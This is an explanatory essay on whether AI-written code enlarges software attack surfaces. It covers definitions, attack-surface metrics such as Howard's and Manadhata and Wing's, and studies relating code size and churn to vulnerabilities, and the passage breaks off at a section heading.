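# Does AI-generated code enlarge the attack surface of software?

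## What is an attack surface, and what would it mean for AI to enlarge it?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's attack surface, in its glossary entry *attack surface*, as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for Windows, according to Manadhata and Wing's *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011). AI models now write a large part of new code. Whether that code enlarges the attack surface of software depends on what we count and what we compare the code with.

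### The terms, in one small web service

Suppose a developer runs a photo-sharing website. Visitors search the public photos by keyword. Members log in, upload photos and write captions. The program is 10,000 lines long and keeps the photos in a folder and the captions in a database.

An entry point is a piece of code that receives data from outside the system. The website has at least three, which handle the search box, the login form and the upload form. It also has exit points, where data leaves the system, such as the page that displays a photo or an error message that shows a stranger the name of the database. A channel is a way to connect to the system, in this case the open network port that browsers use to reach the server. If the developer leaves another port open to manage the database from home, that port is a second channel.

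Some entry points are less obvious. Manadhata and Wing point out that an attacker can write to a file that the system reads later. On the photo site, a visitor could upload a malicious picture that sits in the folder until a nightly job opens it to make a thumbnail, so the job takes in a visitor's data even though no visitor contacts it directly. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2021) begins by comparing software to a house, where a burglar considers the doors and windows but also a tree that someone could climb. Drawing on 1,444 vulnerability reports and catalogued weaknesses, it lists configuration files, plug-ins, and the installation and update of a program as entry points, alongside the familiar input boxes and file uploads.

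A vulnerability is an error in software that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the search code pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types a well-chosen fragment of database language instead of "sunset" may get the captions of every private photo. This mistake is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A CVE identifier refers to one particular vulnerability, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same one, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The vulnerability must be publicly known and in a specific product, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. If the programmers of ten published photo-sharing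 programs each made the search-box mistake independently, and somebody reported all ten flaws, there would be ten CVEs but only one CWE. A flaw that nobody has reported has no CVE.

Researchers look for flaws mainly through static analysis and exploit tests, whose results mean different things. Static analysis searches code for suspect patterns without running it. It would flag the search code, but it might also flag a maintenance script that builds a database command from text only the developer can supply, which is not a vulnerability. An exploit test attacks the running program by sending the hostile search and checking whether private captions come back. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

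Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities in a given amount of code, usually per thousand lines, so five vulnerabilities in the site's 10,000 lines give a density of 0.5. Churn is the amount of code added, changed or deleted over a period. If the developer adds 300 lines in a week and deletes 100, the program grows by 200 lines but its churn is 400. Changes often arrive as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that can be reviewed before somebody merges it into the project.

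### A flaw is not a way in

The attack surface is distinct from the flaws behind it. Suppose the photo site still contains a function for importing albums from a rival service that closed years ago. The function has a serious error, but nothing calls it, so the error adds no way in. If the developer then adds a second login page, for people who print photos professionally, that page adds a way in even if its code has no mistakes. *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, an archived draft by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists login screens, forms and file-upload screens among the entry points that each introduce some risk.

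Manadhata and Wing count even a sound page against the system because software ships with vulnerabilities its makers do not yet know of, and assumptions that hold today may fail later. The printers' login page, for example, may rest on a password library in which somebody finds an error next year. When that happens, an attacker has less to work with if the system has fewer ways in. They say their measure of attack surface does not represent code quality, so a system can have a large attack surface and few vulnerabilities.

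The buggy import function could still become a risk. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing treat a vulnerability as a gap between a system's intended and actual behaviour. They think the gap may not be too serious if it concerns only states the system can never reach, but they warn that a later change to the program could make those states reachable. Adding an "Import album" button would do this for the import function. One reason churn matters as well as size is that changing a few lines can expose old code that nobody has read for years.

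Theisen's *Reusing Stack Traces* sets out a procedure for finding the code an attacker can reach. It starts with a list of every function that accepts input from outside the system, then adds every function that those call, and repeats this until the list stops growing. On the photo site, the upload form leads to a resizing function, which leads to an image decoder, perhaps one that the developer took from a public library and never looked at. The decoder is reachable even though no web address refers to it. The procedure overestimates what an attacker can reach, since a listed function may have a faulty line that the attacker's data never gets to. The paper counts all the listed functions as part of the attack surface. It is clearer to keep that term for the entry and exit points, the channels and the untrusted data, and to call the functions behind them reachable code.

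### Amount, exposure and flaw rate

AI could make the photo site easier to attack by changing any of three things. The first is the amount of code and how fast it changes. The second is exposure, meaning the number of ways in and how open each one is. An upload form that anyone on the internet can use is more open than the same form behind a login. The third is the flaw rate, the chance that a given piece of reachable code contains a vulnerability.

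Strictly, only exposure is attack surface, but public usage is looser. In *What is an attack surface?*, the web-security company Cloudflare defines it as the points of entry and the vulnerabilities together. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint, also includes both known and unknown vulnerabilities. Definitions vary among researchers too, and Moshtari and colleagues also cite one that includes the amount of exposed code. When a commentator writes that AI is expanding the attack surface because a scanner found flaws in AI-written code, the evidence concerns the flaw rate. It may be good evidence of danger, but distinguishing flaws from exposure helps in choosing a remedy, since a flawed page needs to be repaired and an unnecessary one removed.

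The factors multiply, and this produces results that a glance at any one of them would miss. The expected number of vulnerabilities in a program is its size times its vulnerability density:

vulnerabilities = thousands of lines × vulnerabilities per thousand lines

The photo site starts with 10,000 lines of code and 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 vulnerabilities. If using AI doubles the program to 20,000 lines and the density falls to 0.35, the site has 20 × 0.35 = 7 vulnerabilities. That is 1.4 times as many (2 × 0.7), even though each line is safer on average. The density would have to fall by at least half to keep the doubled program from having more vulnerabilities than the original.

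That calculation is more favorable to AI than it looks, because the 0.7 is an average over the whole program. If the old 10,000 lines keep their five vulnerabilities and only the new 10,000 lines have the lower density, the total is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, which is 1.7 times the original. The new code would need only 0.4 times the old density to bring the whole program's average down to 0.7 without changes to the old code.

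How many of these vulnerabilities an attacker can reach depends on exposure. Suppose that 4,000 of the original lines are reachable and that flaws are spread evenly through the code. In the table, the program is still doubled and the average density is still 0.35, and only the placement of the new lines varies.

| Where the new code goes | Total lines | Reachable lines | All vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities in reachable code |
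|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new code (density 0.5) | 10,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Tools that run only on the developer's laptop | 20,000 | 4,000 | 7 | 1.4 |
| The same mix as before | 20,000 | 8,000 | 7 | 2.8 |
| New public pages | 20,000 | 14,000 | 7 | 4.9 |

With the same amount of code and the same density of flaws, the site could end up somewhat safer than it began or with well over twice as many reachable vulnerabilities. The figures are invented, and the assumption that flaws increase in proportion to lines of code needs testing against real programs. But the example shows why a flaw rate alone is not enough to determine whether the site has become safer.

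### How AI writes code now

In code completion, the older form of AI assistance, the developer begins typing a function, a language model proposes the next line or block, and the developer accepts or rejects it. A coding agent takes on a whole task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The developer of the photo site might ask an agent to add a way to reset a forgotten password. The model's reply includes a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file that handles logins. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle continues through edits, compiler errors and test runs until the model's output marks the task as complete. Some agents then submit the work as a pull request.

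How much of this a person sees varies widely. The developer can approve every edit and every command. Robbes and colleagues note that particularly trusting users, and careful ones who rely on extensive tests and a sealed-off environment, set the software to accept every action automatically. A reviewer may still read the pull request afterwards, but some people skip that step too and judge the program only by whether it seems to work. They can then easily miss an unnecessary web address or an open port, because the password reset works just as well with it.

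The best current figure for AI's share of new code comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code entirely. They estimated that they had written another 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaled to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. JetBrains sells programming tools. Answers varied widely: about 22% of respondents said agents wrote more than four fifths of their code, and developers working mainly in JavaScript, TypeScript or Go, all common choices for a site like the photo service, put the agents' share at 54% to 55% on average.

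Other counts give very different numbers because they measure different things. Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 code repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages, and reports declared AI involvement in 5.32% of commits (saved sets of changes) in July 2026, up from 0.48% the previous August. Many developers don't declare their AI use, so 5.32% is a minimum. Maintainers of such heavily used packages may also hand less of their work to agents, but a count of declarations can't show whether they do.

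### More than what?

"Enlarge" implies a comparison, and a claim about AI and the attack surface may rest on any of three.

The narrowest comparison sets AI against a human on the same task. For example, a model and a programmer could each write the photo site's upload form, and a researcher could compare the flaws, or the entry points, in the two versions. Robbes and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Peng and colleagues, which had 95 programmers build a web server and measured how much faster they finished with the completion tool Copilot. This design is the best way to isolate the flaw rate, but it shows almost nothing about the amount of code, because the experimenter fixes the task in advance. A developer who can get an upload form in ten minutes may go on to ask for video, comments and a public programming interface, and the experiment would miss those additions.

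Comparing one project before and after it adopts AI does capture that growth. Researchers can track the photo site's size, churn and entry points month by month. But it is hard to know what caused any change, since a team may start using a coding agent in the same month that it hires three people or prepares a big release. Comparing the project with similar ones that did not adopt AI helps, if researchers can identify them. Agents often leave traces, such as a credit in a commit or a file of instructions, and Robbes and colleagues used these to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted agents by February 2026. But developers can switch off some of the traces, so some projects counted as non-adopters will have been using agents.

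The widest comparison is between all software before and after AI coding tools spread, and it is the only one of the three that includes programs that would not otherwise exist. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) emphasizes these services, apps and libraries, which nobody would have written without AI. If a camera club uses an agent to build its own photo site, there is no human-written version to compare it with. Without the agent, the club would have had no site, and so no entry points or flaws, or it would have used a large commercial service whose security it knows nothing about. Causes are also hardest to separate in this comparison. Robbes and colleagues criticize reports by the firm GitClear for this reason, since GitClear tracked churn and duplicated code over the years after Copilot's release but could not tell which of the code came from Copilot.

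These comparisons can give different results without contradicting each other. An agent might write a safer upload form than the photo site's developer would have written, yet the site could still gain reachable vulnerabilities because it now has six forms instead of one. The camera club might also put a login page online, giving attackers a target that would not have existed a year earlier.

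## How is an attack surface measured?

Howard's method for Windows started with a list of 17 features that attackers had often used, such as open network ports, guest accounts and web pages that run code. He gave each feature a weight and added up the weights of every instance on a running machine. Howard and colleagues later extended the list to 20 features and explained how to calculate the total, which they call the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. An open port adds 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if Windows starts it by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator privileges. A service with both properties adds 2.1, over five times as much as a service with neither.

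The scores matched what people already believed about Windows. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 by default and 395.4 after a security checklist had removed unneeded services and accounts. Windows 2000 scored 342.2 by default and 305.1 after the same exercise. The Code Red worm did not affect machines in the stripped-down state. Windows 2000 turned the web server on by default, and many people who suffered from Code Red or a second worm, Nimda, did not know they were running it. The match is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems, because the features it counts came from the history of attacks on Windows, which made the scores likely to agree with that history.

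Howard and his co-authors were wary of the total. It adds unlike things, such as ports and accounts, so a machine with many open ports and few accounts can get the same score as one with few open ports and many accounts. They advise comparing one class of feature at a time, and they call it a big mistake to compare a Windows total with a Linux one. They also based the weights on their own knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they drew up a list of 14 features from security bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they treated all 14 as equal. Manadhata and Wing wanted a method that people other than Howard could apply.

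### Which parts of a program count

Their metric replaces the list of features with definitions. Everything outside the program is its environment, which consists of a user (the attacker), other programs, and a store of data such as files and database records. A function, or "method" in their terms, is a direct entry point if it receives data from that environment in any of these ways:

- A user or another program calls the function and passes it data.
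- The function reads data from the store.
- The function calls another program and gets a result back.

On the photo site, the function behind the search box and the nightly job that opens uploaded pictures are both direct entry points. If the site used an outside map service to look up where a photo was taken, the function that received the reply would also be a direct entry point.

An indirect entry point is a function that gets outside data from a direct entry point or from another indirect one. The upload function passes each picture to the image decoder, so the decoder is an indirect entry point. A direct exit point returns results to an outsider, writes to the store or passes data to another program, and an indirect exit point supplies data to a function that does. Exit points are counted because some attacks exploit what a program sends out. For example, an attacker might plant a link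 in a shared folder so that a program trying to write to its own temporary file overwrites someone else's file instead.

The definition adds channels and untrusted data items to the entry and exit points, which makes the attack surface a triple of sets. A data item is untrusted if it persists between runs of the program and a direct entry point reads it or a direct exit point writes it. Cookies, configuration files and stored captions can qualify. The words a visitor types into the search box do not, because the function that receives them is already counted. Because the set of entry and exit points includes indirect entry points, it contains many functions deep inside the program, which are part of what the previous section called reachable code.

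### More ways in, more potential attacks

Manadhata and Wing call one system's attack surface larger than another's if each of its three sets contains everything in the other's matching set, and at least one contains more. They prove that, all else being equal, every potential attack on the system with the smaller surface is also a potential attack on the other system, which has at least one more.

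The proof treats a program's behavior as sequences of actions, and a potential attack is any sequence that includes an input to the program or an output from it. Suppose the developer of the photo site adds a page for ordering prints and changes nothing else. Every earlier sequence is still possible, and because outsiders can call the new page, there is now at least one new sequence that includes a call to it. The same argument applies to a new channel, because a function that needs the new port could not have run without it.

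The result depends heavily on that broad definition of an attack. Even a paid order for a print counts as a potential attack, because it is an input. Adding a page that shows the shop's opening hours enlarges the set of potential attacks, as does opening a database port to the whole internet. The theorem does not account for how likely any of these sequences is to do harm. It also cannot rank two systems when each has something the other lacks. If the developer removes the upload form and adds a public programming interface, neither version of the site has the larger surface.

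### Weights for damage and effort

To compare such cases, Manadhata and Wing give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio: the harm an attacker could do through it, divided by the work of gaining access to it. For a function, damage depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over a function gains its powers. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type, because a file can carry a program and some other kinds of record cannot. Effort depends in all three cases on the access rights an attacker needs. The measurement is a triple of sums:

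attack surface measurement = (sum of ratios over entry and exit points, sum over channels, sum over untrusted data items)

Keeping the sums separate avoids adding together unlike things, such as ports and accounts. But one system can then score lower than another on functions and higher on channels, so whoever compares them has to decide which matters more.

Manadhata and Wing compare their formula with the usual one for risk, in which the probability of each event multiplies its consequence. For functions this would be:

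risk = sum of p(m) × ratio(m)

Here p(m) is the probability that function m has an exploitable vulnerability. They set every p to 1 because they judge this probability too hard to estimate and because a function with no known flaw may still have an undiscovered one. They call this choice conservative. But the ranking would be the same if every p were 0.01, so the assumption that matters for comparisons is that p is the same for every function.

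By design, the metric leaves out the chance that a function contains an exploitable flaw. Suppose two functions on the photo site each have a ratio of 5. One is a mature image decoder with a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the other is a hastily written caption editor with a 20% chance. They contribute 0.05 and 1.0 in the risk formula, but both contribute 5 in the metric. If an AI model wrote the same functions as a person but with half or twice as many flaws, the score would not change.

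### Two mail servers

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the method to Courier and Cyrus, two open-source servers that let people read their email over a network. The programs are similar in size, at about 33,000 and 34,000 lines. The researchers listed the standard C library functions that bring data into a program or send it out, and counted any server function that calls one of them as a direct entry or exit point. They then marked where the code changes the server's privileges and where it checks a user's password, to determine each function's privileges and whether an attacker would need to log in to reach it. They counted a function once for each combination of privilege and access under which it can run.

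The numbers in brackets below are the values they assigned. Root is the account with full control of a Unix machine, and "cyrus" is a special account that can read every user's mail.

| Server | Privilege of the function | Access the attacker needs | Direct entry and exit points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root (5) | none (1) | 45 | 45 × 5/1 = 225.00 |
| Courier | root (5) | user login (3) | 31 | 31 × 5/3 = 51.67 |
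| Courier | ordinary user (3) | user login (3) | 141 | 141 × 3/3 = 141.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | none (1) | 33 | 33 × 4/1 = 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | anonymous login (1) | 33 | 33 × 4/1 = 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | user login (3) | 33 | 33 × 4/3 = 44.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | administrator login (4) | 35 | 35 × 4/4 = 35.00 |

Courier's total is 417.67 and Cyrus's is 343.00. More than half of Courier's score comes from the 45 entry and exit points that run as root and need no login, although Courier has far more functions that run as an ordinary user. Cyrus also scores lower on data items, at 66.50 against 72.13, but Courier scores lower on channels, at 2.25 against 3.25, because Cyrus opens an extra port on which users edit their mail filters. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the administrator. An administrator who fears that an attacker will gain higher privileges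 on the machine has reason to compare the functions and prefer Cyrus, while one more concerned about open ports has reason to prefer Courier.

The ranking on functions depends on the value of 4 assigned to the cyrus account. The researchers placed the account below root, but above an ordinary user because it can read everybody's mail. But if the mail is the only thing worth protecting on the machine, taking over the cyrus account is about as damaging as taking over root. With a value of 5, Cyrus's total becomes 428.75, the higher of the two. Any value above about 4.87 reverses the order.

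Manadhata and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the weights and found that Courier had the larger score for almost all the values they tried. However, they kept the steps between privilege levels equal, so whenever they raised the value for cyrus, they raised the value for root by twice as much. They never tried values that treated the two accounts as almost equally dangerous.

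Their comparison of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, was less stable even within that test. With small steps between privilege levels and large ones between access levels, ProFTPD scored lower, at 349.7 to Wu-FTPD's 444.6. With large steps for privilege and moderate ones for access, it scored higher, at 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. The two programs have almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 and 109, so which one scores higher depends on the weights given to privilege and access.

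Manadhata and Wing accept that the exact values are subjective and that no tool can assign them automatically. The 2007 report suggests medium steps between privilege levels and medium or large ones between access levels, so that both attributes affect the result. The values may still not match the harm an attacker could do, so a user of the metric would be wise to try several sets of weights and distrust any ranking that changes with the weights.

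### Does the score track danger?

Manadhata and colleagues checked their assumptions in two ways, first by surveying 20 experienced administrators of Linux systems. Nineteen agreed that functions were a proper dimension of the attack surface, 19 agreed on channels, and 17 on data items. Fourteen thought the damage potential-effort ratio indicated how likely attackers were to use a resource, and four disagreed. Only nine accepted a channel's protocol as a sign of its damage potential, and only nine accepted a data item's type. Those who objected argued that the danger lies in the functions that process the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. The researchers concluded that it might be better to give every channel and data item the same damage potential.

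The second check used 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many bulletins covered several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a function, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft's severity ratings tended to be higher when the vulnerable function ran with more privileges, and lower when the attacker needed greater access rights.

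Both results support the choice of inputs more than the score itself. Microsoft bases its severity ratings on an attack's impact and difficulty, which are close to damage and effort, so some correlation was to be expected. Every bulletin also describes a known vulnerability, so the sample contains no harmless entry points for comparison and cannot show whether programs with more entry points are attacked more often.

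A third study tested the score on real changes to software. Manadhata and Wing expected patches that remove vulnerabilities to lower the score, because they make a program safer. Most of the patches in open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD did so. But a developer can also introduce or repair errors like the SQL injection in the photo site's search box without changing the score. The repair changes how the function builds its database command, but the function still receives the same data from the same visitors and runs with the same privileges.

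The metric does reflect changes in who can reach a flaw. The Sasser worm exploited an error in a Windows interface open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. Manadhata and Wing offer such cases as anecdotal evidence for reducing the attack surface. The cases illustrate well how the protection works, but a few selected successes cannot establish how often it works.

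### A version for web applications

The mail-server method requires the source code. *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application* (Heumann, Keller and Türpe, 2010) proposes a metric with 22 components that a tester can work out mostly by using a website and watching its traffic. File upload scores 8 if the site allows it. A site's own search function scores 2, and one that relies on an outside search engine scores 4, because the site's developers do not control that engine. Scripts from the site itself score 5 and scripts from other sites 7. For components based on counts, such as the number of cookies or of outside domains the site contacts, the metric converts the count to a scale from 0 to 10.

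The overall score is the length of the resulting vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. If a site scores 15 before it accepts uploads, adding an upload form raises the score to √(15² + 8²) = 17. On a site that already scores 30, the same form raises the score only to about 31, although the form is no safer there. In Manadhata and Wing's metric, by contrast, a new function adds its full ratio however large the total already is.

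Heumann and colleagues scored six sites and applications by hand, out of a possible 60.79. Two simple information sites scored 14.63 and 16.83, three document-management systems scored between 16.98 and 21.34, and the music network last.fm scored 35.74. They had expected large, complicated sites to score higher, and last.fm clearly did. The information sites scored surprisingly close to the document systems because, with few exceptions, a feature adds the same amount to the score however much of it there is. A photo site with six upload forms therefore gets the same 8 for file upload as a site with one. Part of last.fm's score came from a banner advertisement that contacted many other sites, so its score might have differed on another day.

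This metric also differs from Manadhata and Wing's in how it treats flaws. If tests suggest that a site fails to check its input properly, for example in a search box, one component rises from 0 to 10, and a site that scored 15 would go to about 18. The same flaw would leave Manadhata and Wing's score unchanged. Including flaws may make the score a better warning, but it mixes exposure with the flaw rate, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell which has changed. The weights are again the researchers' estimates, which they say future versions should replace with tested values.

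Moshtari and colleagues cite a review that sorted definitions of the attack surface into six kinds, centered on methods, adversaries, data flows, features, barriers and reachable vulnerabilities. Two studies that both report a larger attack surface may therefore have counted different things.

### Defences, hidden functions and extreme cases

A smaller score can also mean a less safe system. Nayak, Marino and colleagues, in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, point out that adding security mechanisms to an operating system may enlarge its attack surface while making it more secure. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, note that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface without necessarily improving security. If the photo site gained a virus scanner that read every uploaded picture with high privileges, the scanner would add entry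 points with high ratios. Manadhata and Wing's metric would not offset that increase for the pictures the scanner blocked, because it does not count the benefit of inspecting input. It does count restrictions on access, so a login requirement, which increases the effort an attacker needs, would lower the ratio of every function behind it.

Their general answer is that reducing the attack surface and improving the code are complementary, and that no single number can capture a system's security. This is a reasonable defence of the metric as one measurement among several. It is much less help to anyone who wants to use the score as a target, because a team could lower its score by removing the scanner.

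The count can also miss indirect entry points. The definition includes them, but Manadhata and colleagues could not find a tool that traced data from one function to the next. They identified only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the file-transfer servers, so they describe their results as underestimates. A count for the photo site could likewise miss the image decoder, even though the decoder handles every picture a stranger uploads. *Reusing Stack Traces*, described above, follows calls between functions, while *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) infers the exposed code from records of program crashes.

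Counting only direct entry points also makes the score depend on how a programmer divides up the work. A program in which ten functions each read from the network has ten direct entry points, but it has only one if those functions get their data from a shared helper that reads from the network for them. An outsider can do exactly the same things to both versions. Someone comparing programmers, human or AI, could therefore mistake a difference in coding style for a difference in exposure.

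Manadhata and Wing point out another problem with their metric. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores 1,000. A system with one entry point whose ratio is 999 scores 999, although the first system seems safer. They reply that the metric is for similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two programs that do the same job, where they do not expect such extreme ratios. This restriction is sensible, but it rules out many comparisons people would like to make. If a camera club builds its own photo site instead of using a large commercial one, the two sites do the same job, but their resources may have little in common.

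Nayak and colleagues prefer to measure what attackers try. Their "exercised attack surface" is the number of distinct vulnerabilities in a computer's installed software that attackers try to exploit in a given month. They calculated it from nearly 300 million reports by security software on more than six million computers. For each of the products they studied, including Windows, Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, attackers had exploited no more than 35% of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. This measure needs no invented weights, but it depends on a record of past attacks, which a new website lacks. Pendleton and colleagues add that attackers may later use an opening that no one has used yet.

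## Do larger and faster-changing programs have more vulnerabilities?

Larger files and frequently edited files tend to have more known vulnerabilities, but neither property is a good guide to which particular files are flawed. Researchers have studied both mainly to help security staff decide what to inspect first. Manadhata and Wing's metric treats every function as equally likely to contain a flaw, whereas these researchers try to estimate the likelihood from countable features such as lines of code, loops and branches, edits to a file, and the number of people who made them.

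### Size and churn in four large programs

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues examined the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), each with over two million lines of code. They labelled a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after its release, and calculated 28 measures for every file. In both programs, 24 of the measures distinguished vulnerable files from the rest. Vulnerable files in Firefox, for example, typically had more lines, more changes and more developers.

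Picking out individual vulnerable files is much harder. A model that combined complexity, churn and developer activity flagged over 80% of the vulnerable files and fewer than 25% of the others. But fewer than 5% of the files it flagged were vulnerable. In one Firefox release, it flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files. If each file took a day to inspect, one engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them all.

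Precision was poor because fewer than 1.4% of the files in either program were vulnerable. Suppose a model flags 80% of vulnerable files and 24% of the rest. In a program with 10,000 files, 100 of them vulnerable, it flags 80 vulnerable files and 2,376 others, so its precision is about 3%. If 1,000 of the files were vulnerable, it would flag 800 vulnerable files and 2,160 others, and its precision would be 27%.

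This happened in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan traced 703 vulnerabilities to the files that developers changed to fix them. One of their models used only the number of lines in a file. They trained it on one release and tested it on a release from about a year later. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely a flagged file was to be vulnerable than a file picked at random, calculated as precision divided by the share of all files that were vulnerable.

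| Chromium release tested | Vulnerable files | Recall | Precision | Precision relative to a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2011) | 12.8% | 35% | 29% | 2.3 |
| 19 (2012) | 4.6% | 31% | 11% | 2.4 |
| 27 (2013) | 3.6% | 32% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 35 (2014) | 1.2% | 35% | 4% | 3.3 |

Precision fell sharply as vulnerable files became rarer, but file size predicted vulnerability about as well as before, or slightly better. It was still a weak predictor, accounting for only 3% to 8% of the variation in which files turned out to be vulnerable in the five releases that Camilo and colleagues analyzed.

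The relationship was also weak in Windows Vista, which had over 40 million lines of code and only 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities by April 2009. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams compared its binaries (compiled program files). The number of vulnerabilities in a binary had a correlation of 0.29 with the number of edits, 0.28 with lines of code and 0.25 with total churn, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

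Their models tended to miss vulnerable code, whereas the Firefox models tended to raise false alarms. About two thirds of the binaries that the churn model flagged were vulnerable, but even a model with all the measures found only about a fifth of the vulnerable binaries. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers trained the models. Shin and colleagues used equal numbers of vulnerable and sound files, which makes a model more likely to flag a file, while Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither study's models found most of the vulnerable code without raising many false alarms.

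### Is each line riskier, or are there just more lines?

A large file could have more vulnerabilities simply because it has more lines in which to make a mistake. The earlier calculation for the photo site depends on this assumption, since it multiplies size by a fixed vulnerability density. Shin and colleagues' figures for inspection effort can be used to check the assumption. They compare how many lines an inspector would read to find the same share of vulnerabilities when choosing files with a model's help and when choosing them at random.

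With the complexity measures, which include the number of lines, the saving for one Firefox release was only 6%, so the flagged code had about 1/(1 − 0.06) = 1.06 times the average vulnerability density. In the other releases, the saving ranged from slightly below zero to 7%. The complexity model mostly flagged big files whose lines were about as risky as any others, which supports the rough rule that vulnerabilities are proportional to code size.

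Models based on churn or on developer activity did better in the same release. They saved 31% to 34% of the reading, so the code they flagged had about 1.5 times the average density. In the Linux kernel they saved at least 28%, so the flagged code had about 1.4 times the average density. Code that changes often, or that many people change, seems to have more known vulnerabilities per line. But part of the difference could arise because developers who keep returning to a file have more chances to notice its flaws, and the studies count only flaws that somebody noticed.

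### Size as a confounder

Size can also make other properties of code appear to cause faults. Suppose a researcher finds that classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) have more faults when they depend on many other classes. Programmers call this dependence coupling. Large classes tend to have more coupling, and they also contain more code that could be faulty, so size alone could explain the finding. A variable that distorts a comparison in this way is called a confounder.

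El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, illustrate the problem with invented figures for 220 classes:

| Classes | Faulty, with high coupling | Faulty, with low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

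Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to how likely a class is to be faulty, though it seems to make a class almost five times as likely to be faulty when size is ignored.

They then tested real measures on 174 classes from a telecommunications program, 70 of which had caused failures in use. Several of the measures predicted faults, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size. A typical increase in coupling (one standard deviation) was associated with 39% higher odds of a fault before the adjustment and 2% higher odds after it. Other measures correlated so strongly with size (up to 0.88) that a study of 174 classes could easily have missed a modest effect separate from that of size.

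Whether to control for size depends on whether size causes the property being measured or results from it. Evanco (2003) objected in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* that a confounder must come before the property it distorts, and size does not come before many of these measures. Suppose an AI model writes an overcomplicated caption editor for the photo site, using 300 lines where 100 would do. The complexity caused the extra lines, so comparing the editor only with other 300-line programs would hide the harm. Controlling for size is right when asking whether each line is riskier, but wrong when asking whether the complicated design led to more flaws.

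The statistical result also looks less general in light of a later test. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) used newer methods to test whether class size mediated the relationship between each of seven measures and defects in 23 systems. It did so consistently for only one, a measure of coupling. For the others, the result varied by system, so they advise researchers to test for the effect in their own data.

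Those studies concern faults in general, but vulnerability research also suggests that many code measures overlap. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, calculated 23 simple measures for about 220,000 functions from more than 750 open-source projects. A classifier that used all 23 scored 20.3 out of 100 on a scale that combines precision and recall, while random guessing scored 4.4. A classifier that used only one did nearly as well, as one would expect if most of the measures largely reflect a function's size.

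*LEOPARD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made such counts more useful by first grouping functions of similar complexity. It then ranked the functions within each group by features such as operations on memory addresses and nested conditions. Flagging 20% of the functions in 11 programs caught 74% of the vulnerable ones. The grouping keeps short, simple functions from being ranked below long, complex ones, but a longer function of the same complexity can still score higher just by containing more of the features.

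### Large commits and relative churn

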